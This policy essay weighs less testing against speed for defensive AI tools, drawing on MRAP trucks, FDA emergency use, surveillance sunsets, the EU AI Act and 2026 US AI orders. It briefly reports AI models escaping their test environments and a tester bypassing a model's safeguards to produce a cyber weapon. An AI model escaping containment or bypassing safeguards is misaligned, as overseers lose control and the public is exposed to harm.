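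The public evidence therefore points much more to close commercial and strategic competition than to a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. It also doesn't show that China is gaining by skipping tests. In January 2025 Sacks praised Trump for cancelling Biden's AI order, which he said had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same, which he thought it "obviously" would not. But China had had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, including security assessments, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. These assessments are partly political, since models must respect "core socialist values", so passing one is weak evidence that a model is safe. Regulators also dropped a stricter licensing rule from the draft rules, and some scholars think this was to help Chinese companies compete.

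Werner (2024) writes in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed to advanced AI and Washington were lagging. She thought China was about a year behind at the time. The gap has narrowed since, but Washington still isn't lagging. Her larger worry was that Chinese leaders would hear the American warnings and decide they had to race. There is a little evidence of this effect. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the White House's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

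For most defenders, the Chinese government's intentions matter less than how soon attackers get better tools. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models. If those models are only months behind the best ones, criminals in any country can soon use abilities that were recently confined to a few companies, whether or not China is racing anyone. That is a good reason to hurry with cyber defences, but it is almost irrelevant to a benefits agency where thieves mostly use stolen passwords.

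### Abiri's three objections

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, but objects that technological leads don't last, that regulation does little to slow companies, and that deregulation can make a country less secure. These objections are about national AI rules, which cover licensing, disclosure and liability as well as testing, so each needs adjusting before it applies to a single defensive tool.

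The evidence that leads don't last includes falling costs as well as test scores. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Researchers also change jobs and publish their methods, and many companies release their models. Some test scores exaggerate how far China caught up, though. On MMLU, a popular exam, the gap between the two countries shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but the best models were approaching full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. Abiri also concedes that even a one-year lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive benefit.

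This objection mostly doesn't apply to a bank or a hospital, and a short-lived advantage can even be a reason to deploy sooner. If attackers will change their methods within six months whatever the bank does, a tool tested for six months will be obsolete before it is used. But if they will change only in response to the tool, testing delays its benefit without shortening it.

Abiri argues that regulation needn't slow companies, citing Britain's financial regulator, which lets firms try new products under supervision in a "sandbox". The sandbox reportedly cut the average time to get authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Abiri admits that badly designed rules are expensive, citing American banking reforms that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a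 year.

The drug example shows the difference between testing and paperwork. The 1992 law let the regulator charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. But a review starts after the clinical trials, and those still take years. A government can therefore save a lot of time on paperwork without shortening a test. For the benefits agency, 12 weeks of testing delays the tool by 12 weeks only if everything else is ready. If the agency spends ten of those weeks negotiating the contract and training staff while it tests a copy supplied by the vendor, testing adds two weeks.

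Abiri objects on security grounds that a race without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities. AI can already help with propaganda and cyberattacks, it may later help people make biological weapons, and developers could eventually build systems that nobody controls. This is a strong objection to carelessly releasing a powerful general model, because an adversary can use or copy it. It barely applies to software that scores benefit claims, because someone who stole that software might learn how to avoid it but couldn't use it to make a weapon.

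A narrower version of the argument does apply, because a defence can itself cause damage. CrowdStrike's faulty update did so even though nobody stole anything and no rival became stronger.

The size of the feared loss also matters. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Anyone who treats defeat as infinitely bad will never think a test is worth the delay. Most defensive tools address losses that people can estimate, such as stolen benefits or cancelled operations, so backers haven't justified less testing until they give an estimate.

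### Armoured trucks for Iraq

As of mid-2008, roadside bombs had caused about three-quarters of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The military could also see that the insurgents were gaining. When it added armour to the Humvee, its standard light vehicle, they built larger bombs and bombs that could pierce heavy armour.

In 2007 the Pentagon began buying thousands of mine-resistant trucks, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts away from the crew. Officials rushed this defence into use because of an adversary's progress, though it didn't involve AI. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes how the Pentagon tested, built and delivered the trucks at the same time.

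The Marine Corps signed contracts with nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each for the first tests. One company couldn't deliver in time and another's vehicles fell short of the minimum requirements. Five companies eventually received nearly all the orders. Testing began in March 2007 and had three technical phases. The first covered blasts and basic driving, and later phases added radios, more powerful bombs and drives of up to 12,000 miles. Troops tried the trucks on simulated missions from October 2007 to June 2008. The Pentagon ordered thousands of trucks before this operational testing began and thousands more before it ended.

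The Pentagon changed when the tests happened but didn't waive them. The Navy official who approved production had ordered the programme to go as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step, and the Pentagon's test office approved the test plan.

By the summer of 2008, about 6,600 trucks were in the field. If the Pentagon had finished operational testing before ordering in bulk, the troops using them would still have been in Humvees or other older vehicles. A year later, 13,848 trucks were in the field.

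Several kinds of defect got through:

- GAO found problems with reliability, handling and safety in the trucks of every company. Some needed new designs or repairs after production, and some trucks weren't suitable for certain missions.
- The Pentagon bought more than 100 vehicles from two companies that it never sent to troops, because the first phase of testing exposed multiple problems. This was less than 1 percent of all the trucks ordered.
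- The trucks were too large and heavy for narrow streets and rough ground. The Pentagon later bought an all-terrain version for Afghanistan.
- With five companies' designs in service, mechanics needed different parts and training for each.

*Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, a report by DOD's test office, found that all six vehicle types protected their crews against the threats in the requirements, but that two were unsuitable for operations, mainly because they broke down too often. The Army's evaluators had rated all six suitable, with limitations. The test office accepted that the need was urgent, but noted that the limited early testing left few opportunities to improve the designs before troops depended on them.

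In *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, Sullivan (2009) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the rush to buy the trucks had been a success. He said this was because the Pentagon used only proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum, made companies compete, gave the trucks priority over every other purchase and had almost unlimited money for them. Other programmes could copy the first three practices, he said, but they couldn't all have top priority and unlimited money.

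His timeline also shows that testing caused little of the delay. Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005, and the Corps at first responded with more heavily armoured Humvees. It signed the first contract for mine-resistant trucks 21 months later. Testing of the main batch began four months after that, and the trucks reached their first official readiness milestone in October 2007. About three-quarters of the time between the request and that milestone had passed before testing started.

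An internal Marine Corps study blamed "gross mismanagement" for the delay, according to 6abc's *Study* (2008), an Associated Press report. The study concluded that roadside bombs had killed or injured hundreds of Marines because officials were slow to act. The trucks cost about a million dollars each, and some officials saw them as a threat to vehicles they were already developing. Dropping every test in 2005 wouldn't have helped while nobody was willing to buy the trucks.

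### Did the trucks save lives?

Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* puts the casualty rate at 6 percent for troops in mine-resistant trucks and 22 percent for those in armoured Humvees. The case for urgency looks very strong on these figures, but the comparison can mislead because commanders may have sent the two vehicles on different missions.

*The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2013) found that replacing light vehicles with moderately armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units at a reasonable cost, but that moving from those to the most heavily protected vehicles didn't appreciably reduce deaths. (Ryan Sullivan is an economist, not the GAO official.)

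Franz Gayl, the Marine Corps official who had written the critical internal study, objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan's data and methods were biased against the heavy trucks. He wanted to compare deaths per attack. They replied that this would miss any effect of the trucks on when, where and how insurgents attacked. Both sides could be partly right, because a truck may protect its crew well while insurgents switch to easier targets. Deaths per attack on trucks would then fall much more than total deaths. Violence in Iraq was also dropping as the trucks arrived, which makes the trucks' contribution hard to isolate.

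More testing in advance wouldn't have settled this, because tests at a proving ground can't reproduce how insurgents change their plans. Hurrying was still a sound decision given what officials knew in 2007. The danger was obvious, blast tests showed that the hulls worked, and a truck that broke down was unlikely to be worse than a Humvee destroyed by a bomb.

### When less testing beforehand is defensible

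An agency that wants to release a defence early has a good case when most of the following are true, and a poor one if the first or second is false:

1. **Somebody has measured the harm.** The measurement should come from a source that doesn't profit from a high figure, or the decision should survive a large error. ID.me's fraud figure and the FBI's count of locked phones were both several times higher than later estimates. If halving a vendor's number would reverse the decision, the agency needs a better number before it skips the test.
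2. **Testers have checked the essentials.** They know that the defence can do its main job, and they have looked for the failure that would hurt people most. For the trucks, this meant setting off bombs under them before worrying about the radios.
3. **Testing is really what is holding up the release.** The agency has already started whatever tests it can run during contract talks, training and installation.
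4. **Failures will be visible and reversible.** Soldiers notice when a truck breaks down. An agency may never notice a genuine claimant who fails an identity check and gives up.
5. **The people at risk are also the people who benefit.** The soldiers who might suffer from a faulty truck were the ones it protected from bombs. A fraud detector can save money for taxpayers while the false positives fall on people who need the money for rent.
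6. **Testing will continue after release.** Someone must have the money to fix what it finds and the authority to withdraw the system if it can't be fixed.

These conditions can justify releasing one part of a defence early and holding back another. Suppose thieves are emptying claimants' accounts this week. The benefits agency could reasonably spend an afternoon testing on old records, then start holding suspicious changes of bank details for a day while staff phone the claimants. A false alarm would mean a phone call for most people. If the vendor's new tool locked accounts on its own, a false alarm could leave the same people without money for weeks, so the agency should test automatic locking before using it.

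## Which rules keep testing in place under pressure?

The benefits agency may decide to test automatic locking, then change its mind a month later when the vendor returns with a more frightening estimate. If the agency has a rule requiring testing, the vendor must get around it as well as persuade an official. Lawmakers and regulators have tried several kinds of rules, but each addresses only part of the argument for speed and has weaknesses.

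### Tests required by statute

US law bars the Pentagon from moving a major weapon past its early batches, called "low-rate initial production", until the weapon has completed operational testing. The Pentagon's test director must report the results before the decision on full production. The manufacturer's employees can take part in the test only if they would also help operate the weapon in combat.

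Congress thereby stopped officials from deciding, before they had results, that early deployment would prevent more harm than it caused. It gave the defence secretary no power to waive the test. The secretary can, however, waive live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a tank or aircraft to see whether it protects the people inside. To do so, the secretary must certify to Congress that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

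But the Pentagon only has to complete the operational test, and can go ahead with full production even if the results are bad. It can also buy very large early batches. Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s when the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. The rule didn't apply to the first interceptors in Alaska because the Pentagon bought them with its research budget, so it never had to make a decision on full production for them.

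Congress opened another gap in 2015, when it created the middle-tier route for weapons that the armed services can field within five years. Projects on this route don't count as major weapons programmes, so the ban on early full production doesn't automatically apply to them. Staff at the test office told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid live-fire tests too.

The law also suits software poorly, because an engineer can copy a program to every base in an afternoon, while a factory takes years to build 1,000 aircraft. A statute for defensive AI would need a different trigger, such as the number of people a tool affects or the point at which it starts acting without human approval.

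### Testers who don't answer to the developer

People who build or buy a defence usually want to release it, which makes them poor judges of whether it works. The Pentagon's test director therefore reports directly to the defence secretary, not to the officials who buy weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's approval, and the president's budget must list the office's funding separately.

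A fatal crash led Britain to set up an independent safety regulator for military aircraft. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had assessed the aircraft's safety carelessly, partly because they assumed that an aircraft type with decades of service was already safe. The ministry set up the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010 and made it separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft.

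Even with a separate budget line, a test office can lose staff if its leadership wants to cut them. Congress required the Pentagon's test office to have "sufficient" staff but set no number, so Hegseth could cut most of its civilian posts without a change in the law. GAO reported that by June 2026, after questions from Congress, the office was analysing whether its workforce matched its workload. A legal minimum, perhaps tied to the number of programmes the office oversees, would have been harder to ignore.

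Testers also need a right to examine the models. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded and sells no AI, but companies decide whether to give it access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

### Checking the threat before relaxing the rules

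An agency can also ask someone with no stake in the answer whether the adversary is really gaining, and whether the gain is dangerous. This review can be quick. In the invented example of the 12-week test, the agency should skip testing only if attackers take more than $2.5 million a week, so the reviewer just has to determine whether losses exceed that figure.

Britain tried something similar in 2016, when the government asked Parliament to confirm the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined dozens of classified cases with a small team of security-cleared experts. He found a proven operational case for three of the four powers, and a real but not yet proven case for the fourth, which let agencies hack many devices at once. His review was advisory, and Parliament granted all four powers.

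Outside reviewers can also exaggerate a threat. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Most of them already thought the agency was too complacent. They forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it actually had. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers who disagree with each other and checking how their earlier forecasts turned out.

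### Emergency permission with conditions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after clinical trials. In 2004 Congress created a faster route, the emergency use authorisation, partly because it feared attacks with germs or chemicals. It works like this:

1. The secretary of homeland security, defence or health finds that there is an emergency, or a serious threat of one.
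2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorisations.
3. A company or government agency applies for a particular product, with the evidence it has.
4. The FDA checks that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
5. If it agrees, the FDA publishes an authorisation with conditions. These can limit who receives the product, and require fact sheets for patients and reports of side effects.
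6. The FDA reviews the authorisation as evidence arrives, and can change or revoke it.

This procedure separates the decision about the threat from the decision about the product. A minister can declare an emergency, but that doesn't show that any particular drug works. The FDA still lowers the testing standard, openly and for a limited time, from substantial evidence of effectiveness to a reasonable belief that the product may work.

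On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and the related chloroquine for some patients in hospital with COVID-19. Doctors could use drugs from the national stockpile to treat those who couldn't join a clinical trial. The evidence came mainly from laboratory work and small, weak studies, and President Trump had already praised hydroxychloroquine in public. Rick Bright, who ran the agency that had applied for the authorisation, later said that political appointees had pressed for wide access.

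In early June, researchers running a large British trial reported that 25.7 percent of patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of those who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the researchers found no evidence that the drug helped. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 11 weeks after granting it, citing these results and the risk of dangerous heart rhythms.

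The FDA's revocation worked because researchers in another country had compared treated patients with similar untreated ones. The FDA hadn't required such a trial when it authorised the drug, so American hospitals could have kept using it for much longer without learning whether it worked. An agency that grants emergency permission for a fraud detector could require a comparison from the start, for example by having staff check a random sample of the claims the tool approves as well as those it flags.

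A defence can also pass a fair test and later stop working. The FDA authorised the antibody drug bamlanivimab in November 2020 and revoked permission to use it alone the following April, at the manufacturer's request. As the virus changed, the share of sequenced American samples expected to resist the drug had risen from about 5 percent in mid-January to 20 percent in mid-March. Fraudsters also change their methods, so permission to use an anti-fraud tool should depend on recent results.

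### Staged rollout with a way back

A staged rollout, like the one CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, protects some people while testing continues. The stages have to be large enough to reveal the faults that matter. Suppose the benefits agency gives the locking tool to 3,000 claimants and the tool wrongly locks out none of them. The agency can then be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrongful lockouts is below one in 1,000. But if ten million people claim benefits, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 10,000 wrongful lockouts.

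Managers under pressure may also move to the next stage on the scheduled date, whatever the test results. The agency can guard against this by deciding in advance how many errors will stop the release, and by naming a person who can stop it without the project director's approval.

Whether anyone can reverse a release depends partly on where the model runs. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to take two models offline worldwide within hours of a government order because customers reached them through its own servers. A developer who has let people download a model can't recall the copies.

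Governments may also restrict who can reverse a release. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that Trump's June memorandum on national security AI seeks contracts under which suppliers can't disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. CrowdStrike withdrew its own faulty file, and waiting for official approval could have made the outage worse. A contract could let the supplier undo its own latest update at once and explain afterwards.

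### Expiry dates and renewal votes

A claim that an adversary is gaining can persist after the facts that supported it have changed. If an emergency measure has an expiry date, its supporters have to make their case again to keep it, while its opponents only have to wait for it to lapse.

Congress gave Section 215 of the Patriot Act an expiry date in 2001 and had extended it seven times by 2011. Many members who voted for those extensions didn't know that the NSA was using the section to collect almost everyone's phone records. An expiry date is of little use if the people voting on renewal can't see what the measure has achieved.

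The 2015 vote was different because Edward Snowden had revealed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had examined its results. Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed on 1 June after senators failed to agree on an extension. The next day President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those linked to particular numbers.

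Congress gave this smaller programme an expiry date too. The NSA shut it down in early 2019, after discovering that phone companies had sent records the agency had no right to receive. The Board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. Its legal authority expired in March 2020. By then the NSA had stopped defending the programme, which made Congress's decision much easier than in 2015.

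Deadlines can also help officials who raise the alarm. In the final week before a law expires, they can warn that any gap will help terrorists, and legislators have no time to check. A review several months before the vote would give legislators time to check such warnings. For an AI tool released under an emergency waiver, the agency could be required to submit its results three months before the waiver ends, or start the test it had skipped.

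### Published waivers with reasons

Under the White House budget office's rules, a civilian official must base any test waiver on a risk assessment of the specific system and how the agency will use it, so a general statement that adversaries are ahead shouldn't be enough. The official must also say which requirement is the obstacle, so outsiders can ask whether the delay comes from testing or from a slow contract. Agencies must now stop using high-impact tools that don't comply and have no waiver or exemption.

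The weakness is that agencies judge themselves. The official who signs the waiver works for the agency that wants the tool, and the budget office receives a report but doesn't have to approve the decision. Agencies also decide which tools are high-impact. A manager could avoid needing a waiver by arguing that a fraud score is only one piece of evidence, even if busy staff nearly always follow it. A short list of waivers could therefore mean that an agency tests carefully or that it avoids classifying its tools as high-impact.

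Publication at least gives auditors and journalists something to check, which they don't have for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

### What the European Union and Britain exempt

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to meet standards for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. Several kinds of defensive AI fall outside these rules.

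| Defensive tool | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Missile-defence software that only the armed forces use | Outside the Act |
| Bank software that detects financial fraud | Excluded from the high-risk category for credit scoring |
| Software that compares a selfie with the applicant's own identity document | Excluded from the high-risk category for biometrics |
| A tool that only protects a power grid's computers from hackers | Generally not high-risk, because the Act doesn't treat it as a safety component |
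| Software that helps officials decide whether to grant, stop or reclaim public benefits | High-risk |

The EU AI Act's national security exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who makes it. It covers AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and private contractors can benefit from it. If a police force later uses a military system to watch a public square, the Act applies. The fraud exemption is also narrower than it sounds. A risk model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal would probably be high-risk, because officials used it to help decide who could keep public benefits.

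The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, as part of a package meant to make European businesses more competitive. It also pointed out that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

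In an emergency, the Act lets a national regulator allow the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and apply for permission immediately afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's results. This is stricter than most waivers, though discarding the results doesn't help anyone police have already arrested because of them.

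Britain has no general AI law, but a Ministry of Defence directive issued in November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires project teams to assess the risks of an AI system throughout its life and keep evidence that it is reliable. Senior officers in each main part of the ministry are responsible for compliance, and the riskiest projects go to senior officials or ministers. The ministry's wider safety policy says that where the law exempts the armed forces, they should aim for results at least as good as the law would require, as far as reasonably practicable.

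That is a sensible way to write an exemption, because it changes the method of testing but keeps its purpose. But ministers can revise an internal directive without a vote in Parliament, and a person harmed by a faulty system can't easily use the directive in court.

The United States is also relying more on internal checks for military and intelligence AI. Under the Biden administration, NIST, a civilian agency, led the testing of frontier models. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the June memorandum brings this work inside the national security agencies and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. Testers inside the agencies can use classified data and real operators, which NIST often can't, but they work for the people who want the system.

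### The June order on access before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

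The order sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what happens if officials find something dangerous. It also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. The service also warns that attackers may target the sensitive information the reviews collect.

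Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version of the order, which had a 90-day review, citing the American lead over China. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that companies had also argued that the longer review would slow their releases. Commercial pressure may therefore explain the shorter review as well as arms-race framing does.

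The order also asks agencies to get AI defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A new clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The hospitals, banks and utilities badly need the help, but the order sets no test for the defensive tools they will receive. A model could be tested for a month on how well it attacks computers without anyone checking whether it works safely on a small hospital's network.

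### Is it licensing in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably used a type of letter that can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

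The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, defending the administration, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. An independent test with published criteria might have settled much of the dispute within days. Commerce later eased its restrictions, and both models were available again by 1 July.

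OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the progressive think tank, returns to the argument in Lawfare. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Some groups that usually want less regulation agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the voluntary programme in practice an involuntary approval system, and the R Street Institute describes the order to Anthropic as the mandatory clearance that Trump had disclaimed.

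A writer at Just Security doubts that the government could lawfully go that far under the June order alone. A permit system needs a statute, and the order doesn't rely on one that would support it. Export-control law may provide that authority, and Rozenshtein finds the argument plausible. But it is unsettled, because traditional export controls assume that the controlled item crosses a border, as Tech Policy Press notes, and customers normally use these models over the internet while the models stay on American servers.

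Public evidence suggests that the government can stop or delay a release, and that companies have good reason to seek its agreement first. Together, these do much of what a licensing requirement would do. But two episodes don't show that every developer needs approval, and OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns.

For testing, the framework's secrecy matters more than its name. Officials completed the framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November officials declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and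 outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same one to every company.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the exact hacking tests secret. If officials published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which flaws interest the government. But the government could still publish who decides, how long they have, what kind of evidence they consider and how a company can appeal. Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could lose access just as they become more useful as an independent check.

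The race argument can support better rules as well as fewer. An article at War on the Rocks warns that every unpredictable pause in access to American models may push customers towards cheaper Chinese ones. It therefore calls for a proper review body of the kind the June order avoided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar shortly before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside experts had judged unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

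### Agreements between rivals

If a developer tests less because it expects rivals to do so, an agreement that binds all of them could remove that reason. The United States and the Soviet Union made a limited agreement of this kind in the 1991 START treaty, which required each side to broadcast the measurements from its missile test flights, mostly without encryption, so that the other could record them. The purpose was to check the missiles' abilities, not to make them safer. The successor treaty, New START, provided for exchanging data on up to five launches a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

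The main American agreement on AI is between companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord also covers today's frontier models. It followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments.

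Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should prevent models from hacking other systems.
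- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The accord would strengthen testing at a company that had no outside evaluator or whose directors never saw the results. But as Mascellino describes it, an evaluator judges whether the company's controls work, and no release has to wait for a model to pass a test. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could add such a requirement later.

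The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. It sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

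Gan, an economist, uses a mathematical model to ask whether the accord would slow a race. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each devotes half its computing power to making its models more capable and 5 percent to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three raised the safety share to 25 percent, the chance would fall only to about 54 percent, because they would also shift computing power from customers to capability research. If they also had to follow a common limit on capability research, the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

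A promise by one company achieves much less than a binding rule. In Gan's model, when one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a binding rule would bring.

The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario, not a measurement. When Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common limit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. In the main example, the ideal limit leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, and no government seems likely to impose a limit that strict. Gan also doesn't try to measure how well audits work. Audits could catch dangerous behaviour in a particular model even if they did nothing to slow the industry.

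International agreements are weaker still. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on severe risks and to hold back models if they couldn't keep the risks within those limits. Nobody can penalise a company that breaks this promise, and Anthropic has since made some of its own promises to delay models depend on what competitors do. For military AI, dozens of states have endorsed an American-led declaration that calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. China and Russia haven't endorsed it, so it does little to reassure a government that fears them.

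Trump said in May 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including biological, nuclear and cyber risks. In *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, published by an advocacy group that supports Trump, Salvador (2026) treats this as a major step towards agreements, but talking about possible cooperation does not commit either country to testing.

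In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states agree not to prematurely develop AI far more capable than people. Such an agreement would require a great deal of trust or very intrusive inspections. Two rivals could more easily begin by telling each other how they test and reporting accidents such as the escapes from test environments. They wouldn't have to hand over their models, and each could use the other's mistakes to improve its own tests.
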